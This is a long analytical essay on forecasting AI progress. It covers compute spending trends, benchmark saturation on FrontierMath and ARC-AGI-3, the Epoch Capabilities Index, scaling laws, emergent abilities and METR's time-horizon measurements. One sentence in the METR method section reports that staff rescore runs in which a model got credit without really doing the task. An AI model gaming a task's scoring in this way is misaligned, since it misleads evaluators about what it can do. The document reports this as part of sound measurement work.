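In a more pessimistic 2025 analysis of construction delays, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which implied a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. It predicted that longer delays would postpone this to around 2035. Spending sped up the following year instead. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. The predicted slowdown may still come, since the longest delays apply to investments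 several times larger.

Financial analysts also underestimated the growth. In January 2026 they expected about $485 billion of capital spending on AI that year, and by July they expected about $730 billion, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Like the solar forecasters, they knew the industry in detail but expected growth to slow too soon.

### Why compute is easier to forecast than ability

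Training compute is measured in arithmetic operations, a unit that is the same in small and large training runs and, unlike a test score, has no maximum. Forecasters can also measure the causes of growth separately and see much of the new supply coming. Satellite photographs and building permits reveal a data center a year or more before it opens, and companies publish their spending plans. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. This forecast was easy because the quarter was already half over, but no one could have predicted a new model's abilities as precisely.

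The evidence on construction also has errors, because Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, whose true capacity can be up to twice or half the estimate. Errors of that size shift the estimated date when a site reaches a gigawatt by months, but they have little effect on a trend of doubling every ten months.

Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as useful evidence because investors lose money if they are wrong. But if investors are all wrong together, a forecast based on their plans will be wrong too.

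Slower growth in compute does not necessarily slow gains in AI ability by the same proportion, because training methods also improve. If compute grows fivefold each year and methods become three times as efficient, the combined effect is the same as 15-fold growth in compute with unchanged methods. If compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold, the combined growth falls to 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute growth has slowed by 43 percent, but combined growth has slowed by only 26 percent.

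That calculation assumes that methods improve at the same rate with less compute. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and some improvements work only in large models. If progress in methods slowed in proportion to compute, as the model by joelbkr and co-workers allows, their combined growth would also slow by 43 percent. The true effect is probably between these two estimates.

AI capabilities can improve faster without faster growth in training compute. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models not trained to reason. Growth in training compute has not sped up similarly. More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5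 and Claude Opus 4, although its initial training used more data than any earlier model's.

Better software can also get more use out of the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Developers can use the extra capacity to let models work on a problem for longer, which often improves the results without more training.

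## AI benchmark scores

Training compute has no maximum, but a benchmark score can't pass 100 percent, and it stops reflecting improvements in a model well before then. Researchers usually describe the relationship between ability and score with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. In the table, ability rises by the same amount from each column to the next.

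| x | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The two middle steps each add 38 percentage points, while the first and last each add only 10. If models improve at a steady rate, their scores rise slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. A straight line through the early scores predicts too little progress, and one through the middle scores soon passes 100 percent.

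How quickly a benchmark saturates depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a designer writing 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark can precisely distinguish models near that level, but no others. If their difficulty varies widely, the benchmark stays useful for longer, but the scores are noisier because only a few questions are close to any one model's level.

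### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months. The benchmark began with 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take experts weeks, and Epoch AI tested models on 48 of them. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro, released that October, reached 13 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in March 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before (henry, QbitAI, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

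A straight line through the July and March scores would have predicted 63 percent for September. A logistic curve through the same two points gives 79 percent, which is closer but still too low.

Some of the difference probably comes from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a new version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems across all tiers. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones in Tier 4. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so errors may have lowered the earlier scores. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent was 18 problems out of 48. If no model could get credit for the 19 faulty problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62 percent. The real effect was probably smaller, since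 some errors may not have changed the answer.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it didn't have. This is evidence against an advantage for that model, but later models could still have one.

ARC-AGI-3 saturated even faster, but only in one of its two test setups. The benchmark consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but leading models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. The results below for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

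| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup with the developer's own memory tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Scores in the second setup are so close to 100 percent that they barely differ between low and high effort, while scores on the same benchmark in the standard setup still differ clearly. If a chart used the standard setup for older models and the second setup for newer ones, part of the apparent progress would come from the added tools.

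With its memory tools, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of game levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks with a method similar to item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The formula in Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

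score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function. The slope α is large when the questions are about equally hard, so a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50 percent on the easy one, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 12 percent on the hard one. Its ability is therefore two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's, which puts the benchmarks four units apart. A third model that scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark is four units ahead of the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

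Ho and colleagues applied this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with fewer than four scores. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The scores alone can't determine the zero point or the size of the unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. So the researchers fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI then converts the results to its published scale, where one of these units is about 24 points. Because the program estimates everything together, new results can slightly change Epoch AI's scores for old models.

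The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models interpret images. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but Fable leads on software by 167 to 164. The ranking therefore depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Todd suggests that Anthropic's version of the index differs from Epoch AI's because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks.

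Ho and colleagues also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, where the logistic curve is nearly flat.

### The trend and its backtests

The top ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI fitted this line to 13 record-setting models, the last of them Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. No model beat that score through the end of August, by which time the line had risen to 165. Epoch AI forecast a score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90 percent range from 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, so the summer without a new record was not a plateau.

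The line did much worse when the type of model changed. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to data up to September 2024, just before the first reasoning models arrived. They chose that date as a hard case, and the line slightly underestimated the following year's scores. The miss is larger in Epoch AI's more recent figures. Its line for models not trained to reason, extended to August 2025, gives about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. At the older rate of about 6 points a year, that gap is almost two years of progress.

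In April 2026 Epoch AI used hindcasts to compare how well eight kinds of curve predicted the next six months of four measures: the ECI, time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. On the first three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward also did well, so the test supports an acceleration but does not establish its shape.

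WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning, so progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks.

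The date of the acceleration is less certain. Ho and colleagues' test found that the growth rate nearly doubled around April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the same month for the ECI but October 2024 for time horizons. Ho and colleagues' test also reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on simulated data that had none, so a positive result suggests a break but doesn't confirm it.

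### Does "steady" depend on the scale?

Critics who think measures of AI have no proper unit conclude that indexes like the ECI can only rank models. Benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the curve researchers assume relates ability to score. If the best models in three successive years score 130, 140 and 150, these critics would accept that each model is better than the last, but not that the two gains are equal.

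| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130 | 140 | 150 | Steady |
| Doubles every 5 ECI points | 1 | 4 | 16 | Accelerating |
| Square root of ECI points above 130 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | Slowing |

The ranking is the same on all three scales. Each scale could fit the benchmark results equally well if researchers changed the assumed curves to match. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether AI progress is really steady or accelerating.

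Epoch AI maintains that the ECI is linear in principle, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This is hard to check because the equal steps depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. The critics accept that using another reasonable curve for every benchmark would probably change the overall picture very little. The larger problem is that benchmarks as different as chess puzzles and science questions may not follow curves of the same shape.

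A forecaster can avoid part of this dispute by choosing the scale that gives the most accurate predictions. If a straight line on one scale better predicts when a model will score 80 percent on a benchmark, that scale is more useful, whether or not its units are the true ones. Hindcasts can compare the scales fairly because dates and benchmark percentages mean the same thing on every scale.

This doesn't settle whether progress accelerated in 2024, because the benchmarks changed along with the models. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and critics calculate that their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average. If the assumed curves don't fully correct for this, new tests that suit reasoning models could make progress look faster than it was. Refitting the index using only benchmarks older than each model would help check this. The case for an acceleration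 is therefore stronger for mathematics and coding benchmarks than for AI ability in general.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can also relate performance to training compute instead of time. The most regular relationship is for training loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token of text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

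L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) and D is the number of training tokens. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the rest of the loss by about 30 percent if the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. Epoch AI researchers later re-estimated the constants, and their values give a reduction of about 34 percent.

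Relationships like this are called scaling laws, and they can hold over a very wide range. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its 2023 technical report.

But a small change in loss can come with a large change in ability. For Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann's team trained, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as much compute would lower it only to about 1.86, and the formula does not predict which new tasks the larger model could do.

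Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern for general ability. Within each family of Meta's LLaMA models, where the models share a training method, estimated ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute added about 9 ECI points on average. This estimate is rough because it comes from three families of four models each, with values ranging from about 7 to 11 points across families.

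### Abilities that appear late

Scores on particular tasks are often less regular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, collects tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, then abruptly do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then accuracy rose sharply. A forecaster with only the smaller models' scores would have seen a flat trend.

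Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often produces sudden jumps in benchmark scores. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each digit is independently right with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each digit | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
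|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Accuracy on single digits improves throughout, but the score stays near zero until the model gets most digits right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on GPT-3's arithmetic, the score rose gradually instead of suddenly. They also found that over 92 percent of the late abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only for choosing the right multiple-choice option.

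All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the sudden jumps in benchmark scores, but the jumps can still matter in practice. A person who needs a correct ten-digit answer has little use for one with eight correct digits. Partial credit helps forecasters more than users, because it can reveal progress before the useful ability appears.

Scoring rules may not explain every case either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring rules gave credit for gradual improvement. The evidence therefore supports both explanations, for different tasks.

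Some researchers build the bend into the formula. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, joins power laws with smooth breaks. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is a measure of error and x is compute or another input. Well below d, the error above the floor a falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. On logarithmic scales, this gives two straight lines with a bend between them. The formula fitted and extrapolated many results better than a single power law did, but it has the same weakness as other tests for breaks. If all the data lie well below d, they contain almost no information about where the bend will be or how steep the line will become.

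Predictable curves are common, but many individual tasks don't follow one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed earlier results and found that only 39 percent of tasks closely followed a simple relationship between training loss and score. On others, scores jumped, got worse with scale or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern.

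Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because the prediction errors partly cancel out. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score on 23 hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. This makes indexes like the ECI a better choice for forecasting overall progress, but they help much less with predicting a single ability.

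Progress on tasks that AI can't do at all is even harder to forecast, because there is no trend to extend. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) cites a 2016 list by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The list did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, all of which later became major uses of AI.

For such tasks, Erdil prefers to estimate the resources AI would need, using the human brain as a guide. Erdil assumes that finding learning algorithms as good as the brain's will take between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ operations in total, with each power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would cover 3 of those 15 powers, giving a 20 percent chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers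 can make up for worse algorithms with more compute. This method can produce an estimate where a trend line can't, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed range.

### Gaps in the record

Testing whether compute predicts ability requires a measure of each for the same models, but both are rarely public. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems (whose parameters anyone can download) had compute estimates but no time horizon, while most closed systems with a time horizon had no compute estimate. Seven systems are enough to fit a trend line but too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of better methods and data.

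Revising a benchmark can also change a trend. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both the old and new versions of its test. On a logarithmic scale, the differences between models were about 21 percent larger in the new version (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent). Two models whose time horizons differed tenfold in the old version would differ about 16-fold in the new one. A chart that joined the two versions without correcting for this could show a change in slope caused by the revision.

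The right correction can depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. For six models tested on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the harder MMLU-Pro, the gaps between models were about 31 percent larger on MMLU-Pro when scores were expressed as plain percentages. On a logistic scale, the gaps were nearly the same on both exams. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent stretch in the scale would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

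The audit also found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from one METR program. Results from the same program can share errors, so they don't confirm one another the way separate studies would. But the share partly reflects which results Costa chose to include. The ECI study alone used 1,324 scores, and Costa describes the 62 systems as a selected sample. The lack of compute estimates for closed models is harder to fix, because only their developers have the figures.

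### What a score stands for

Even a reliable benchmark score doesn't establish what a model can do outside the test. GPT-6 Astra solved almost every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, but it scored 3 percent on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model had $300 of computing per problem and had to produce a proof that a computer could check. Tier 4 problems are also research-level, but their authors already knew the answers. The two scores measure different abilities, and Astra might have solved more of the conjectures with a larger budget.

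When ARC Prize launched its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had general intelligence. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

Examining what each question requires can make benchmark scores more informative. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that rates questions on 18 kinds of demand, which can show whether a benchmark tests the abilities its designers intended. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that average accuracy alone is of little use for explaining why a model succeeds or predicting whether its abilities will carry over to other tasks. Detailed ratings could help with both, but they still describe performance on test questions.

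*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends paying more attention to quantities that matter in themselves, such as how much people use AI and what they will pay for it. These have meaningful units, but they respond more slowly and also depend on prices, regulation and how quickly people change the way they work.

*If Anyone Builds It* objects to extrapolating perplexity, and the same objection applies to the ECI. Epoch AI's trend gives a 90 percent range of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model at the end of 2026, but nobody can yet list what a model at 176 could do that a model at 166 could not.

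## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR designed the time horizon to express AI ability as the time a skilled person needs for a task, which is a more familiar unit than an index score. An employer can't tell from a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, whether a model can do a day's work. The trend in time horizons is one of the steepest in AI, and its slope has changed at least once.

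### How METR measures a time horizon

Drew Nguyen and Fithian describe the set of tasks that METR used through May 2026. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest would take a person about 30 hours. METR gets from these tasks to a time horizon in three steps:

1. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt each task, usually four of them per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
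2. The model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Staff look for runs in which it got credit without really doing the task, and rescore them.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants that METR estimates for each model. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50 percent horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

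Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6.

| Human time | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

This model's 80 percent horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio for real models. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

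The 50 percent horizon mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, rather than an even chance of success on each one, so running the model again will often not help. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83 percent of the time, compared with the 60 percent they would expect if the attempts were independent.

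The human times are not fully reliable. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had too few valid human successes and used an expert's estimate instead. The contractors who attempted the tasks also had no prior knowledge of the projects. METR compares them to new hires and thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would need for similar work in a familiar job.

### From seven months to less than four

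In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. The early part of the record depended heavily on 66 very short tasks, so they also measured growth from 2023 to 2025 without those tasks. The rate was within 11 percent of the longer trend.

Later estimates gave shorter doubling times. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and the first part of 2025. The last row of the table gives the November 2026 estimate by Kinniment and colleagues.

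| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | 15-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold | 42-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | 110 days (3.6 months) | 10-fold | 100-fold |

A forecast changes greatly depending on whether it uses the first row or the last. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In two years, that would grow to about 290 hours (seven weeks of full-time work) at the old rate, or about 2,700 hours (16 months) at the new one.

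### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

A faster rate over a few months can be due to chance, so Epoch AI ran its April 2026 hindcasts. The table lists the eight curves it compared. Each formula gives the logarithm of the time horizon, where t is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it means for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The doubling time never changes |
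| Two groups | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Reasoning models can have their own level and slope |
| Line with an optional bend | Chosen by BIC | The doubling time changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Growth speeds up, but more and more gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The growth rate rises as a power of time |
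| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date |

For time horizons, the hindcasts started with data up to January 2024, and Epoch AI chose the six-month forecast period in advance. To test the ranking's stability, it left out one observation at a time. It counted any curve that outperformed the top-ranked curve in at least 5 percent of these trials as one of the best.

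A separate line for reasoning models fit best on every measure except WeirdML, but several curves fit individual measures nearly as well. These curves give very different forecasts, since one goes to infinity.

The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because a forecaster at the start of 2024 didn't know that reasoning models were coming and had no reason to give them a separate line. Epoch AI was looking for an acceleration, so apart from the candidates made of straight lines, every curve it tested could only bend upward. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether an S-curve would have predicted better.

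### Why growth sped up

The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which are the most obvious explanation. But Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power on each problem, and models began to write out their reasoning before answering. The benchmark data can't separate the effects of these changes.

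Reinforcement learning best explains the pattern across measures, because progress sped up in subjects where a computer can check the answers but not on WeirdML, where the conditions were unusual and developers had not focused on them in training. If this explanation is right, fast growth should spread only as far as developers can find ways to check a model's work.

Developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, but the length of tasks AI can complete did not jump suddenly. Before GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that more reinforcement learning might raise it to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50 percent faster than the long-run average.

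The gains might also be a one-off, as *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of a developer's training compute and grows 25-fold a year while total training compute grows fivefold. Its share of the total would be 5 percent after one year and 25 percent after two. It would reach 100 percent before the end of the third year, and from then on it could grow only as fast as the total. Horizons might then go back to growing about threefold a year. Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to this limit.

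### Could the acceleration come from the tasks?

A time horizon depends on the tasks as well as the model. If some long tasks are barely harder than short ones, a small gain in ability will be enough for a model to complete all of them.

Nguyen and Fithian found such a stretch in METR's data. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise steadily over most task lengths, but it hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's curve did on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95 percent confidence intervals.

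GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes in early 2025. The best models therefore passed through the flat stretch around the time of the suspected break in 2024, which makes the size and date of that break harder to trust. But the flat stretch can't explain fast growth since early 2025, because the best models had passed it by then.

This problem also affects the published chart less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, the points lay almost exactly on METR's after rescaling. Because METR forced a straight line through the flat stretch, it had in effect measured general ability on its tasks. The steady growth is real on that scale, but a horizon of "15 minutes" should not be taken too literally.

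Errors in the human timings could also create a false trend. METR treats each human time as exact. When ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty included, the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14 percent. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since a task that many contractors fail is harder than the successful contractors' times suggest. The doubling time barely changed.

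METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which could still bias the slope. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. If those people were twice as fast as an ordinary professional, the longest tasks would look half as long as they should, while the short ones would be unaffected. The published trend would then be too slow, because it would be missing one doubling. It has between eight and nine doublings from GPT-4's 4 minutes to the 27 hours of late 2026, so adding one would shorten the average doubling time by roughly 10 percent.

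### A forecast of a plateau

Early in 2026, two groups of forecasters drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same chart. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that the data supported a plateau at least as well as continued growth. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025, and found that the curve's midpoint had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

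A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The best models around the midpoint date had horizons of about two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling, at about five hours. METR had added that model to its chart in December, but it was not among the 15 models in the fit. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of its 95 percent confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

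The way Ge and colleagues measured error probably contributed to the mistake. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a factor-of-two miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizons themselves, so a 20 percent miss on GPT-5 (27 minutes) counts almost 50 times as much as a factor-of-two miss on GPT-4 (4 minutes). The last few points therefore determined the shape of the curve, and a brief slowdown among them looked like the approach to a ceiling.

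They also proposed a more interesting model, in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The first curve represents the base language model, and the second represents what reasoning adds. When the first levels off, the second can keep the total growing for a while. The estimated midpoints are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's old trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

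That forecast was closer, but still too low. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes gives about eight hours for July 2026. With reasoning then near its midpoint, the total could at most roughly double again, to about 16 hours. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. The dates they projected proved wrong, but that does not refute their underlying argument that growth will continue only if developers find the next method in time.

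### Cotra's forecast and the change of tasks

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast made on January 14, when the record task length was five hours, set by Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. The forecast gave a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than 40.

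Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that forecast was much too low and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with an interval reaching 66 hours. But the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours.

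With a few weeks of the year left, the best measured horizon is 27 hours. That figure, from November, is not directly comparable with Cotra's forecasts, which were about METR's old set of tasks. The old set could not give reliable readings above 16 hours, so METR updated it with longer and harder tasks. Taken at face value, the new figure would make the January forecast excellent and the March revision a mistake.

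The two sets of figures are inconsistent. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is 2.25-fold growth in nine months, or a doubling time of nearly eight months, but METR estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon in November would have had a predecessor with a horizon of about 5 hours in February.

One way to reconcile the figures is to assume that the new tasks give horizons about 2.5 times shorter for the same model. Then 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to about 68 hours on the old ones. That is well above the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, so the forecast would be too low. The March guess would be too high, but by less than a factor of two.

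The correction is a guess because it depends on the estimate for Opus 4.6. If that model's true horizon was near the bottom of its interval, at 5.3 hours, the two sets of tasks give consistent results and the January forecast stands. Settling this would require testing the same models on both sets. A forecast of time horizons should specify the tasks as well as the date so that it can be scored fairly.

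### Tasks that take weeks

Harder tasks may only postpone the problem. They are expensive to build and to time, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason difficulty should keep rising with human time as it did on shorter tasks. If difficulty barely rises between 30 and 300 hours, a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen the horizon, and if it rises steeply, further gains would look like a plateau.

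Cotra gives a reason to expect that, beyond some length, longer tasks won't be much harder for AI. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on the last, but a month-long software project usually consists of parts that different people could build separately. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, and many long projects may be more like that set of problems than they appear. If so, AI agents that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

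Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. The agent would also have to be reliable, because one that completes each part half the time would get through ten in a row about once in a thousand tries, unless it can notice its failures and repeat the work. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. Projects that people can easily divide would then count as shorter, which would make very long tasks easier to compare.

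### Tasks that need judgment

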